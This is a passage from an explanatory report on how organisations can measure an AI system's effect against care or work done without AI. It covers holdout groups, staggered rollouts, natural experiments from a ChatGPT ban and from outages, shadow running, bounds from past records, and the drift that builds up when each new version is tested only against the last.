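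|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 588,000 | 588,000 | 1.2 million |
| 10% | 343,000 | 3.1 million | 3.4 million |
| 5% | 327,000 | 6.2 million | 6.5 million |
| 1% | 315,000 | 31.2 million | 31.5 million |

A small holdout can therefore cut the number of women screened without AI by almost half at most, because the comparison needs about 313,000 of them however large the AI group is. The additional women in the AI group would be screened with AI anyway, but reaching the required number takes time. A programme that screens 2 million women a year would need more than three years with a 5% holdout and almost 16 years with a 1% holdout, and it would probably have replaced the software by then.

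A holdout meant for retraining may be nearly large enough to test a system with a bigger effect. With the pre-eclampsia figures, holding out 12,684 women would give about a 65% chance of detecting the score's benefit, and holding out about 18,000 would give 80%. The actual chance might be lower because, late in the five years, doctors would be using an old score that probably helps less.

### Errors too rare for a holdout

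Suppose the imagined hospital's triage tool doubles the death rate, from 1% to 2%, among patients with an unusual condition who make up 2% of its visits. The hospital's overall death rate would rise only from 2.00% to 2.02%. Detecting that change would take about 7.7 million patients in each group.

If the hospital already suspected that the tool was failing these patients, it could limit the comparison to them, and about 2,300 in each group would be enough. But only 200 of its 10,000 visits a year are from such patients, so even an equal split would take 23 years. Many hospitals would have to pool their results. If they didn't know which condition to look at and tested 50 conditions at the 5% level, they should expect two or three false alarms.

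Even most national services are too small for a holdout to detect changes in very rare outcomes. To show that a system has raised the risk of a certain kind of death from one in 100,000 to two, a trial needs about 2.4 million people in each group. A holdout would contribute almost nothing here, but a reviewer might still find such an error from a single case if a person would never have made it.

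### Acting against the system's advice at random

A holdout withholds the system's advice. An organisation can instead keep the advice but do the opposite of what it recommends in a small random share of cases. This suits selective labels problems such as the bank's. Its model refused 400 of 1,000 loan applicants, and the bank could not tell whether 200 of those 400 would have defaulted or only 24.

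Suppose a lender wants to know whether about half of the applicants it refuses would default, or only about one in 20. If it lends to each of 400 refused applicants with a probability of 5%, it will make about 20 such loans. About ten will default in the first case and about one in the second, so a few months of repayments would probably be enough to tell which is true.

To estimate how many of all 1,000 applicants would default, the bank uses inverse-probability weighting. Each applicant $i$ who gets a loan counts as $1/\pi_i$ people, where $\pi_i$ is the probability with which the bank gave that person a loan:

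$$\hat{D} = \sum_{i\ \text{with a loan}} \frac{Y_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $Y_i$ is 1 if the applicant defaults and 0 otherwise. Applicants whom the model approved count once, since they were certain to get a loan. A refused applicant who got a loan by chance counts 20 times, standing in for the 19 similar people who didn't.

The estimate is right on average, but the large weights make it noisy. Its variance is the sum of $(1-\pi_i)/\pi_i$ over everyone who would default if given a loan. If 200 of the refused applicants would default, the standard error is about 62 people when the bank accepts 5% of them and about 141 when it accepts 1%. The bank can save money by accepting more of the borderline applicants and fewer of the worst ones, but then a single default in the worst group might add 100 to the estimate. Weighting cannot correct for leaving out people who have no chance of a loan. The bank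 must also record each probability when it makes the decision.

This method is harder to justify in medicine, because acting against the system's advice could mean sending home someone whom both the doctor and the system think is ill. With a held-out patient, the doctor still uses her own judgement. A hospital could restrict the method to close calls. If it normally treats patients above a 20% risk, it could decide at random whether to treat those between 18% and 22%, who lose little either way. It would then learn about borderline patients but not about those whose predicted risk is far from the threshold.

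### Rotating holdouts and permanent ones

A service can draw a new holdout each year so that nobody goes without the system for long. With a 3% holdout, 26% of people would be held out at least once over ten years, while a permanent holdout would leave the same 3% without the system the whole time.

But rotation brings in people who have already used the system, and the system's effects may last after it is switched off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* describes an experiment in which the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists. When it was switched off, they still followed those accounts and saw their posts. A rotating holdout on such a network would measure the effect of switching the algorithm off, which is smaller than the algorithm's full effect. The same problem could arise with a doctor who treats held-out patients only now and then, because the system may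 have a lasting effect on her skills.

Online companies have the most experience with holdouts, and even they rarely keep one for long. Most of their experiments last two weeks or less, though at least seven platforms run some for three months or more, according to *Evaluating for the long term* (2026). Facebook tested notifications for over a year, and Google Search has studied how people gradually learn to ignore adverts. But the companies' staff agreed that experiments could not usually run long enough to observe the long-term business results they care about, so they extrapolate from short ones.

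A result from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, suggests why this is risky. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a seven-week test of a search feature, with 667,206 users who had it and 665,830 who did not. The feature's benefit rose sharply for two weeks, then levelled off and fell slightly. Anyone who extrapolated from the early trend would have overestimated the later benefit, though launching the feature would still have been the right decision.

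Twitter kept a much larger holdout, leaving nearly 2 million daily active accounts on an unpersonalised feed in reverse chronological order. Years later, Huszár and colleagues (2022) used this group in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* to measure how much the algorithm amplified politicians' posts. They found that it favoured the mainstream right over the mainstream left in six of the seven countries they studied. Without the holdout, they would have had no comparable users to measure against. But the algorithm could still affect what holdout users saw, because the accounts they followed could share posts it had promoted.

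*SQR* (2018), a guide to running online experiments, warns that companies usually leave long-term holdouts running and eventually end them "without any learning". It recommends a long-term holdout only when it has a clear purpose, for example when users may respond differently over time, when users take a while to discover a feature, or when an early gain is so large that the company's financial forecasts depend on it.

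### Randomising each new model for a short time

Hospitals could also run short experiments like the companies'. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* suggests that every diagnostic algorithm or electronic decision aid could, and perhaps should, go through such a test. Many medical outcomes take years to appear, but in emergency care, hospitals soon know how long patients stayed, whether they needed intensive care and whether they came back. If electronic records already contain these outcomes, the test adds little work.

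The test would also take place while experts are still unsure which method is better and staff can still work without the model. Hospitals could repeat it with each major version, although a comparison group without AI becomes harder to arrange each time.

A single hospital would learn little in three months. In that time, the imagined hospital could put 1,250 patients in each group. With an ordinary death rate of 2%, it would have an 80% chance of detecting harm only if the tool raised the rate to about 3.9% or more. If 100 such hospitals pooled their results, they would have the same chance of detecting a rise to about 2.16%.

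When every clinic will eventually get a model, evaluators can randomize the order in which clinics start using it. In this design, called a stepped-wedge trial, the clinics still waiting serve as the control arm for those that have started. Chislett and colleagues mention that researchers in Wales used a stepped-wedge trial for a model that predicts emergency hospital admissions. Clinics may accept this design more readily than a permanent holdout, but the baseline disappears when the last clinic starts.

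### Is it fair to the people held out?

A doctor who could see a useful score but doesn't look at it seems to let her patient down. Clinical equipoise can't justify this if everyone already accepts that the score helps. Chislett and colleagues concede this, and instead justify retraining holdouts as a way to keep the score accurate so that future patients benefit, rather than as a way to gain knowledge.

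Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues go further and argue that it is often unethical not to have a holdout. A holdout confines the harm to the people in it, while every alternative they consider leaves the whole population with a less accurate score. Their pre-eclampsia figures support this argument. Being held out raises each woman's risk of the disease by about 1 in 310, and a good score prevents far more cases among everyone else than the holdout adds.

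A holdout that lowers the total may still be unacceptable, because the held-out patients bear a risk mainly for other people's benefit. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score. In their model, this makes $k$ infinite and the best holdout empty.

Chislett and colleagues compare two real models to show where holdouts might stop being acceptable. The Scottish score estimates a person's risk of an emergency admission over the next year. A family doctor considers it along with much other information, and there is usually time to correct a mistake, so a holdout may be acceptable. The Epic Sepsis Model checks hospital patients every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Withholding its alerts could kill someone within hours, and the patients are too ill to consent. Chislett and colleagues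 think a holdout there would be a "gross violation" of research ethics.

They also notice that the worse it is for a patient to have no score, the worse it usually is for everyone to have an inaccurate one. The argument for a holdout is therefore often strongest when withholding scores is hardest to accept. A committee could first set a limit on the risk to any one patient, then compare totals only for designs that stay within it.

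The argument from future accuracy applies to holdouts used for retraining, but not to those that only test whether the system works. If the hospital doubts that the system works, that uncertainty, known as equipoise, can justify the test. Otherwise, the hospital has to justify the test on the grounds that the risk is small.

### Consent, opt-outs and stopping

Asking for volunteers respects patients' choices, but people who volunteer to go without a score probably differ from those who don't. A model trained on them may therefore be less accurate for everyone else, especially groups who seldom volunteer. Chislett and colleagues prefer random selection on statistical grounds, and suggest that holding out whole clinics might be easier to defend than holding out individuals. Everyone at a clinic would then get the same care, although patients elsewhere might get better care. If the clinics were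 unusual, the new score would be biased too.

An opt-out is a compromise, and the English mammography trial EDITH uses one. It distorts the data only slightly if few people use it. Suppose 3% of patients opt out and their risk is 10%, while the other 97% have a risk of 5%. The average risk estimated from the holdout would then be 5%, while the true average is 5.15%.

Ethics committees customarily waive consent when requiring it would make a low-risk trial impractical, according to Vogt, Heck and colleagues in *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*. Researchers can also ask for consent after randomisation. Most people surveyed in *Ethical Acceptability of Postrandomization Consent in Pragmatic Clinical Trials* found this acceptable, but the example was a common food supplement, and they might feel differently about a cancer scan. Online companies are a poor model for consent.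 *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media users are not asked for consent and rarely know that they are in an experiment.

A holdout also needs a rule for when to end. A holdout for retraining can end once it has the planned number of patients. In a holdout for testing, an independent board should check whether either group is clearly doing worse, as the safety board did in the heart drug trial CAST. But if the board tests the results ten times at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm, so trials usually require much stronger evidence at the early checks, such as significance at the 0.1% level.

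A permanent holdout makes this harder because the checks never end. If the board keeps testing at any fixed significance level, it will eventually find a "significant" difference by chance. And if it stops the holdout because the system is clearly helping, the service loses its baseline and won't notice if the system later gets worse. Short holdouts at fixed intervals, say three months every two years, avoid some of these problems because each has its own end date and a good result in one does not cancel the next.

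### Do people dislike experiments?

Public opposition could end a holdout that an ethics committee has approved. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies, with 5,873 people, of how common such opposition is. In one, a hospital director wants to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director had the precautions printed on doctors' badges, some that the director had them displayed on posters, and some that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which worked better. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

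The pattern appeared in most of the other scenarios, including one about the design of self-driving cars, where 28% objected to an experiment comparing two policies, while 12% and 19% objected to the policies themselves. A scenario about basic income showed no clear effect. In the four experiments where Meyer and colleagues analysed participants' comments, 18% of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had been asked or told. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a policy made that complaint, although the policies were also imposed without anyone's consent.

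Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, object that people may dislike one of the options rather than the experiment. Suppose that 30% of diners can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with either ingredient is bad for 30%, but 60% could object to an experiment that assigns the two desserts at random, even if none of them minds experiments. The fair comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of the option they like less. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated this for seven of Meyer's nine scenarios, the dislike of experiments disappeared. The experiments scored 3.48 on average and the less preferred options scored 3.44.

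They had other doubts about the two remaining scenarios. In one, the hospital director who tests badges against posters knows of two ways to save lives but, for no stated reason, gives each patient only one, while the director who just puts up posters seems to know of only one. In the other, a doctor who assigns blood pressure drugs at random appears unsure how to treat his patients and may be running an illegal trial.

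Vogt, Meyer and colleagues later used the stricter comparison, asking each of 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other people to rate both options and the experiment. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below their less preferred option, and 6% to 35% rated it above their preferred one. On average, participants showed a clear dislike of the experiments on the badges and posters and on blood pressure drugs, but not of the trials of new COVID-19 drugs and vaccines, perhaps because nobody expected doctors to know the answer already.

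Replications have not settled how general experiment aversion is. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar and two colleagues, 2023) reports one close replication of an earlier study, which found the aversion again, and six with altered scenarios, which mostly did not. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that the altered scenarios changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which change mattered. The aversion seems real in some situations, but it depends heavily on what people think the experimenter already knows.

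All these studies used imagined decisions, so they don't show how many patients would opt out of a real holdout. They also mostly compared two options that people found acceptable. Once an AI system is the accepted standard, many people would consider care without it worse, and if Dietvorst and colleagues are right, that alone would make them object. A hospital would then reduce objections more by choosing cases where the old method is still good care than by explaining the value of randomisation.

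## Comparisons that need no permanent group without AI

A hospital that can't keep a permanent holdout can still compare its AI system with the old method. It can use the period when the system is being rolled out, or an unexpected outage. It can also run the old method in the background without acting on its results, or use records from before the system was introduced. These comparisons are usually easier to accept than a permanent holdout, but each depends on assumptions that a randomized trial would not need.

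### Switching hospitals over in random order

*Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes VITAL-MD, a stepped-wedge trial in which four South Korean teaching hospitals switched in random order to DeepCARS, an AI system. DeepCARS estimates a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours from heart rate, breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature. Several members of the research team work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS.

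All four hospitals started with usual care in April 2025. They switched to DeepCARS one at a time, about 2.4 months apart, and all four were using it in the last period, which ended in March 2026. The bottom row of the table shows a hypothetical case in which DeepCARS has no effect, but cardiac arrests become rarer during the year for another reason, such as better staffing.

| | Apr–Jun | Jun–Aug | Aug–Nov | Nov–Jan | Jan–Mar |
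|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals on usual care | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospitals using DeepCARS | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients with a cardiac arrest (invented) | 7.0% | 6.5% | 6.0% | 5.5% | 5.0% |

The average rate is 6.5% under usual care and 5.5% with DeepCARS. A useless tool would therefore seem to prevent about 15% of cardiac arrests only because the hospitals used it later in the year. Every stepped-wedge trial's analysis has to account for this confounding by calendar time.

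The usual remedy is to compare hospitals within the same period. Between August and November, for example, two hospitals use each method, and the rate is 6% with both. Statisticians can combine all the periods in a model such as

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{arrest}) = \alpha_h + \beta_t + \theta X_{ht},$$

where $\alpha_h$ allows for differences between hospitals and $\beta_t$ for changes over time. $X_{ht}$ is 1 if hospital $h$ uses the system in period $t$ and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ is the system's effect. The model assumes that time affects all the hospitals alike. With only four of them, a single local change, such as a new head of intensive care at the first hospital to switch, could noticeably distort the result.

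Kim and colleagues compare DeepCARS with the conventional warning scores the hospitals already used. They argue that leaving patients unmonitored would violate clinical equipoise, because professional bodies recommend such scores, and that a trial should measure a tool against the care it would displace. Yet they cite a Cochrane review which concluded that the conventional scores may make little or no difference to cardiac arrests or deaths. The trial can therefore show whether DeepCARS is better than the conventional scores, but not whether either is better than no score.

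The design also needs many patients. Kim and colleagues assume that 6.7% of high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest under usual care and that DeepCARS would cut this by 40%. Their trial needs about 7,000 such patients for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, while a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 2,200. A 20% reduction would still be valuable, but their trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

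The main analysis covers only patients whose DeepCARS score crossed the alert threshold at least once, an expected 7,000 out of about 73,000. This makes sense for measuring the benefit of alerts, but it leaves out patients whom only an older score would have flagged. DeepCARS could harm these patients because it replaces the older scores on the staff's screens. A secondary analysis will look at the patients without alerts, but cardiac arrests among them are rare, so a small increase would be hard to detect.

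Kim and colleagues expect results in 2027. Repeating the trial at these hospitals would mean switching DeepCARS off in random order.

### When a ban or an outage removes the AI

Sometimes a regulator or a technical fault switches an AI system off for some people and not for others. Economists call this a natural experiment, because it creates a comparison group without a researcher assigning anyone to it. One began in Italy on 31 March 2023, when the data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban lasted four weeks.

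Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, used the ban to study 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal who shared their work on the website GitHub. They measured how many projects, code changes and requests to merge code each person produced per week. To account for other changes that spring, they used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the countries without a ban from the change in Italy.

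Suppose that Italian programmers averaged 6.00 contributions a week before the ban and 5.90 during it, while those in the other two countries went from 5.40 to 5.67. Italian output fell by less than 2%, but output elsewhere rose by 5%. If Italy would otherwise have had the same rise, its programmers would have made 6.30 contributions. The estimated effect, as a ratio, is

$$\frac{5.90/6.00}{5.67/5.40} \approx 0.94,$$

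or a drop of about 6%. These weekly figures are invented, but the actual estimate was similar, a drop of 6.4%. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of GitHub users, with no significant change among the others.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the ban, output in Italy would have changed in the same proportion as elsewhere. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference in trend in the eight weeks before the ban. This supports the assumption, but it can't rule out that something else affected output in Italy at the same time as the ban.

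Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They compared four working days before the ban with four after it, using Austria, France and Spain as controls. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days without ChatGPT, and the quality of their work improved. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing beginners down.

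Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effects on software projects, but that can't be the whole explanation, because they estimate a 7.9% drop among all users in the first week of the ban. The studies also differ in that Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a person produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted how much. Both results would make sense if beginners worked on more days but got less done.

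Researchers also disagree about which other chatbots Italians could use during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues write that neither had yet launched in Europe. Both teams say that GitHub Copilot, an AI tool for programmers, still worked. Studies of the ban therefore measured the effect of losing one AI tool, not all AI. Some people also seem to have evaded the ban with virtual private networks, which would make the measured effect too small.

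Outages allow shorter but more frequent comparisons. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during ChatGPT outages. Another study, reported by Singapore Management University, found a drop of roughly 10% of average trading volume. These drops are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT, but they don't show whether it improves their trades.

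Researchers now have many more outages to study. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports 51 days of major disruption across four AI apps in the first quarter of 2026, up from 6 a year earlier. But an outage caused by heavy demand will tend to happen when people are unusually busy, which could hide part of the drop in their output.

### Why a sudden outage overstates a tool's value

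The value of a tool is usually how much better people do with it than they would with a well-organised alternative. During a sudden outage, they have had no time to set one up. They may be out of practice, and the old software, instructions or staff may be gone.

In an earlier example, a developer's task took 10 hours before AI and now takes 8 with it, or 12 without it because of lost practice. On the day of an outage, the task might take 15 hours, because the developer first has to work out what the AI had been doing. Compared with the outage day, AI would appear to save 47% of the time, but compared with the years before AI, it saves only 20%.

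*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), a diary study of office workers who went without language models for four days, argues that abrupt removal is the only way to see how deeply people have built these tools into their work. That makes outages useful for planning backups, but they largely measure dependence, and people can depend on a tool that is no better than what it replaced.

This bias was probably small in Italy because ChatGPT was only four months old, so few programmers could have lost much skill. The same ban today would probably make AI look considerably more valuable compared with the old way of working, even if the AI had not improved.

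Comparisons based on very short outages can also overstate how much AI helps, because people may put work off until the service returns. After the Italian ban ended, programmers' reviews, discussions and reports of problems rose to 9.6% above their earlier level. Bonabi and colleagues think ChatGPT had freed up time for these activities, but some of the increase may have been postponed work.

Most hospital outages are too short to reveal serious harm. In two days, the imagined emergency department sees about 55 patients, one of whom would normally die. Even if the tool doubled the death rate, there would be too few deaths to show it clearly.

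### Comparing early and late adopters

A tool rarely reaches everyone at once, which lets researchers compare users with non-users. The study of mammography software (CAD) did this, and others have since done the same with programmers. *Coding Beyond Your Training* (Quispe, 2026) followed 5,838 programmers for 28 months as they began using the coding agent Claude Code at different times. Programmers who had not started yet served as the control group. The study estimated that starting to use Claude Code raised output by 41 commits (saved code changes) a month.

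This comparison assumes that the programmers would have followed similar trends if none had adopted the tool. But people may adopt a coding agent because they are about to start a big project, in which case some of the 41 extra commits would have happened anyway. A stepped-wedge trial avoids this problem by randomising the order in which groups start using the tool, but nobody randomises when a programmer tries a new tool. The programmers left in the control group may also be unusual, as with CAD.

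The choice of outcome matters as much. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which draws on data from more than 100,000 programmers, found that the most autonomous AI agents led to 180% more commits but only 50% more projects. An evaluator who counted only commits would greatly overstate the increase in finished work.

*Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* distinguishes care without a model from four ways of using one, based on whether clinicians strictly follow its recommendations and whether they can carry out the treatment they choose. A model might fail at one hospital because its predictions are poor, and at another because there are no free beds for the patients it flags. Researchers comparing adopters with non-adopters can't tell which problem occurred unless the records show what the clinicians did.

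### Running the old method silently

In shadow running, a second method processes the same cases but nobody acts on its output, so no patients have to be treated without AI. Hospitals usually do this with a new AI system before they rely on it. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, call this a silent trial and introduce CANAIRI, an international group that is writing guidance on such trials. The new system runs on the hospital's own computers with data from current patients, so staff can check how accurate it is locally, whether it works equally well for different groups, where to set the alert threshold, and whether it fits their way of working.

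To keep a baseline, a hospital could reverse the roles once the AI is in charge and leave the old method running silently. Suppose that the AI and the old triage scale both assess 10,000 patients and disagree about 600. Experts review those cases without knowing which method gave which answer. They side with the AI in 390, with the old scale in 180 and with neither in 30. The difference in accuracy is

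$$\frac{390 - 180}{10{,}000} = 2.1 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The other 9,400 cases don't affect this difference, because when two methods give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong. The hospital therefore needs expert opinions on only 6% of its patients. However, the experts never see the cases that both methods got wrong, and there may be many of these if the AI learned from records that the old method helped create. The experts may also miss the same things as the AI if they trained with it.

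Using patients' outcomes instead of expert opinions helps with only some of the disagreements between the old scale and the AI. If the old scale rates a patient urgent and the AI doesn't, she waits, and the hospital will learn that the AI was wrong if she gets worse. If only the AI rates her urgent, doctors treat her at once, and when she recovers, nobody can tell whether she needed the quick treatment.

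The more basic limitation is that shadow running compares predictions, not the consequences of acting on them. It doesn't show what a nurse would have done with the old scale's advice. Kim and colleagues cite CoMET, a randomised trial in which showing staff an AI estimate of each patient's risk did not improve outcomes. A silent trial would also have missed one of the main worries about CAD, that radiologists took a missing mark as reassurance, because that kind of error appears only when people see the output.

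### Two weather forecasts for the same day

Weather forecasting suits parallel running unusually well, because a forecast doesn't change the weather. Two systems can predict the same storm, and forecasters can then check which was closer. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began operating an AI system, AIFS, in February 2025 alongside its physics-based system, IFS. In July that year, it added a set of 51 AI forecasts with slight variations to show the range of possible weather (ECMWF, 2025). Users receive forecasts from both systems.

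The arrangement continued in 2026, when ECMWF upgraded both systems on 12 May. It reported that the new AI version predicted waves substantially better than the physics-based one in the medium range, and that it also predicted snow cover better (ECMWF, 2026). In a presentation to users, ECMWF compared the AI system's overall gain in accuracy to that from about ten years of ordinary research (ECMWF, 2026).

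The two systems are not independent, though. Each AI forecast starts from the "analysis", an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere that combines observations with a short physics-based forecast. The May upgrade made the analysis more accurate, but it made the existing AI forecasts significantly worse because the AI had been trained on analyses from before the upgrade. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* explains that staff used five months of test data to adapt the AI to the new analysis. An error in the analysis could skew both forecasts in the same way, and comparing them would not reveal it. Forecasters would have to check both against direct observations.

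ECMWF can't retire its physics-based system while the AI depends on that system's analysis, so this dependence also protects the baseline. In 2026 the physics-based system was still the only one that could supply the full range of forecasts at the required level of detail. Hospitals don't have a similar reason to keep their old triage scales.

That protection may not last. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (November 2026) describes starting real-time runs of an AI system that forecasts directly from observations, without the analysis. Some other comparisons already ended with the May upgrade, when ECMWF stopped running AI models from outside developers, such as Aurora and GraphCast.

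### Limits from old records

A hospital that kept its records from before AI can also use them to put bounds on how much good or harm an untested model could do. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, treat such records as a trial with only a control arm and ask what could have happened to the same people if a model had raised alerts about some of them.

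- If the model raises no alert, the outcome is the same as before.
- If it raises a correct alert, the outcome is at least as good as before, and at best perfect.
- If it raises a wrong alert, the outcome is no better than before, and at worst as bad as possible.

With outcomes on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), let $\bar y$ be the old average for everyone. Let $q_c$ and $q_w$ be the shares of people who would get correct and wrong alerts, and $\bar y_c$ and $\bar y_w$ their old averages. Then

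$$\bar y - q_w\,\bar y_w \;\le\; \text{average with the model} \;\le\; \bar y + q_c\,(1-\bar y_c).$$

Suppose that 1,000 patients arrive with dizziness and 50 of them have had a stroke. Without a model, 60% of the stroke patients and 90% of the others recover well, 885 in all. A cautious model would raise 40 correct alerts and 30 wrong ones. At best, all 40 stroke patients with an alert would recover well, 16 more than without the model. At worst, none of the 30 patients with a wrong alert would recover well, 27 fewer than without the model. The total would therefore be between 858 and 901.

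If the hospital lowers the threshold so that the model raises 45 correct alerts and 250 wrong ones, the range becomes 660 to 903. The range widens as the model raises more alerts because the old records provide less information about what would happen.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on data from bail hearings, in which an alert warned the judge about a high-risk defendant. The outcome score rose if the defendant appeared in court and fell if the judge imposed bail.

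| Alert if the risk score is | Defendants with an alert | Lower bound | True average | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 | 28.1% | 0.624 | 0.696 | 0.764 | 0.140 |
| Above 1 | 80.2% | 0.349 | 0.695 | 0.803 | 0.454 |

The true average was almost the same under both rules, but the old records left more than three times as much uncertainty about the second rule. Adding data from a simulated trial of the first rule narrowed the bounds for the second from 0.454 to 0.331.

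Bounds that come only from old records always include the old average, as the formula shows, so they can never prove that a model helps or harms. They are useful for showing the most harm a model could do. A committee might approve a short test of the cautious stroke model, which could lead to at most 27 fewer good recoveries per 1,000 patients, and refuse a test of the other model, which could lead to as many as 225 fewer.

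Even that limit depends on strong assumptions. One is that a missing alert changes nothing, which the experience with CAD gives reason to doubt. The hospital must also know the correct answer for every patient, such as whether they had a stroke, and the model's predictions must not change that answer. Zhang and colleagues provide tests that can expose false assumptions, but the tests require a trial of at least two models, which old records can't supply. The records also become less relevant as patients and treatments change.

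### What each design can detect

| Design | Main cost | Main assumption | Errors it can detect | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered rollout | Some sites wait, and the trial needs many patients | Time affects all sites alike | Common harms that appear within months | Rare or slow harms |
| Ban or outage | Little beyond the analysis | Both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend | Large, immediate effects | Slow harms, and dependence that looks like benefit |
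| Uneven adoption | Little beyond the analysis | Adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed the same trend | Large differences that last | Harms hidden by differences between adopters and others |
| Shadow running | Upkeep of a second method, and experts' time | Experts can recognise the right answer | Wrong predictions where the methods disagree | Errors both methods make, and harm from how people react |
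| Bounds from old records | Keeping the records and establishing the right answers | Correct alerts never harm, and a missing alert changes nothing | A risk of large harm from wrong alerts | Actual harm, and false reassurance |

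## What is lost when each version is tested only against the last

Developers update AI systems far more often than hospitals compare them with care that uses no AI. Most new versions only have to do about as well as the ones they replace. In medicine, the standard test for such claims is the non-inferiority trial, and researchers have long worried about what happens when one such trial follows another.

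### How a non-inferiority trial works

Researchers use this design when it would be wrong to give anyone a placebo. Suppose a drug is known to prevent deaths, and a company has a new one that is cheaper or safer. Half the patients get the old drug and half get the new one. As in the MASAI mammography trial, the new option only has to stay within a set margin of the old one. GAO's *New Drug Approval* (2010), a report by the US Congress's audit office, points out that a drug can pass even if the whole confidence interval favours the old one, which means the trial has shown that the new drug is worse.

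The evidence that the new drug beats a placebo is indirect. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, write $\theta_{SP}$ for the standard drug's benefit over a placebo in earlier trials and $\theta_{NS}$ for the new drug's benefit over the standard one. The new drug's benefit over a placebo is then

$$\theta_{NP} = \theta_{NS} + \theta_{SP}.$$

Nobody observes $\theta_{NP}$ directly. To leave room for error, researchers may require the new drug to keep at least half of the standard drug's benefit.

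The margin for how much worse a successor may be depends heavily on how it is calculated. In an early trial of the lung cancer drug docetaxel, patients without it died at 1.78 times the rate of those who took it. If that figure were exact, a successor could have a death rate up to 78% higher than docetaxel's and still be no worse than a placebo. But the confidence interval ran from 1.14 to 2.86. Requiring the successor to keep half the benefit, and allowing for the uncertainty, lowers the margin to about 20% in a trial with 400 deaths. A stricter method lowers it to about 7%.

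All of this assumes that the standard drug still works as well as it did in the old trials. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that a drug's advantage over a placebo may have shrunk since anyone last measured it. According to GAO, the FDA became wary of non-inferiority trials for ear and sinus infections for similar reasons. These infections often clear up without treatment, so it is hard to tell how much the comparison drug helps. A triage tool that beat the nurses' old scale five years ago may also have lost some of its advantage.

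The trial must also be able to detect a difference if there is one. Sloppy work tends to make two drugs look alike, which causes a new drug to fail an ordinary trial but pass a non-inferiority trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of participants switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A comparison of AI versions can't detect a difference either if the benchmark is so easy that every version scores 99%, or if the nurses in a trial ignore both versions.

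*Through the looking glass* explains that non-inferiority trials have no internal check for this problem. European regulators therefore suggest adding a placebo group where that is ethical. In a trial of two AI versions, a group without AI would provide that check.

The comparison drug also needs good evidence of its own. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* argues that we usually learn little from comparing two unproven treatments. Many AI tools have this problem from the start, because nobody measured how the first version affected patients.

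### How small losses add up

Suppose the first version of the imagined hospital's triage tool misses 100 urgent patients a year, while the nurses' old scale would miss 120. The hospital accepts an update if it misses at most 5% more patients than the previous version. After $k$ updates, the tool can miss up to $100 \times 1.05^k$ urgent patients a year.

| Updates so far | Most misses allowed, compared with the last version | Most misses allowed, compared with the first version |
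|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 105 | 105 |
| 2 | 110 | 105 |
| 3 | 116 | 105 |
| 4 | 122 | 105 |
| 5 | 128 | 105 |

After five updates, the tool could miss 28% more patients than the first version and still have passed every test. It could be worse than the old scale after only four updates. With a 20% margin, which MASAI used, five updates could multiply the errors by about 2.5.

These are worst cases. A version that is worse by the full margin normally passes only 2.5% of the time. If each test is large enough that an equally good version passes 90% of the time, a version that is worse by half the margin passes about 37% of the time. The chance of five such versions passing in a row is less than 1%.

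Very large tests remove much of this protection. With tens of millions of cases, a developer can measure the difference so precisely that a version with 4% more errors than the last passes a 5% margin nearly every time. After five such updates, the system makes 22% more errors than the original. A developer can also try many candidates and release one that passes by luck.

### How common the drift is in medicine

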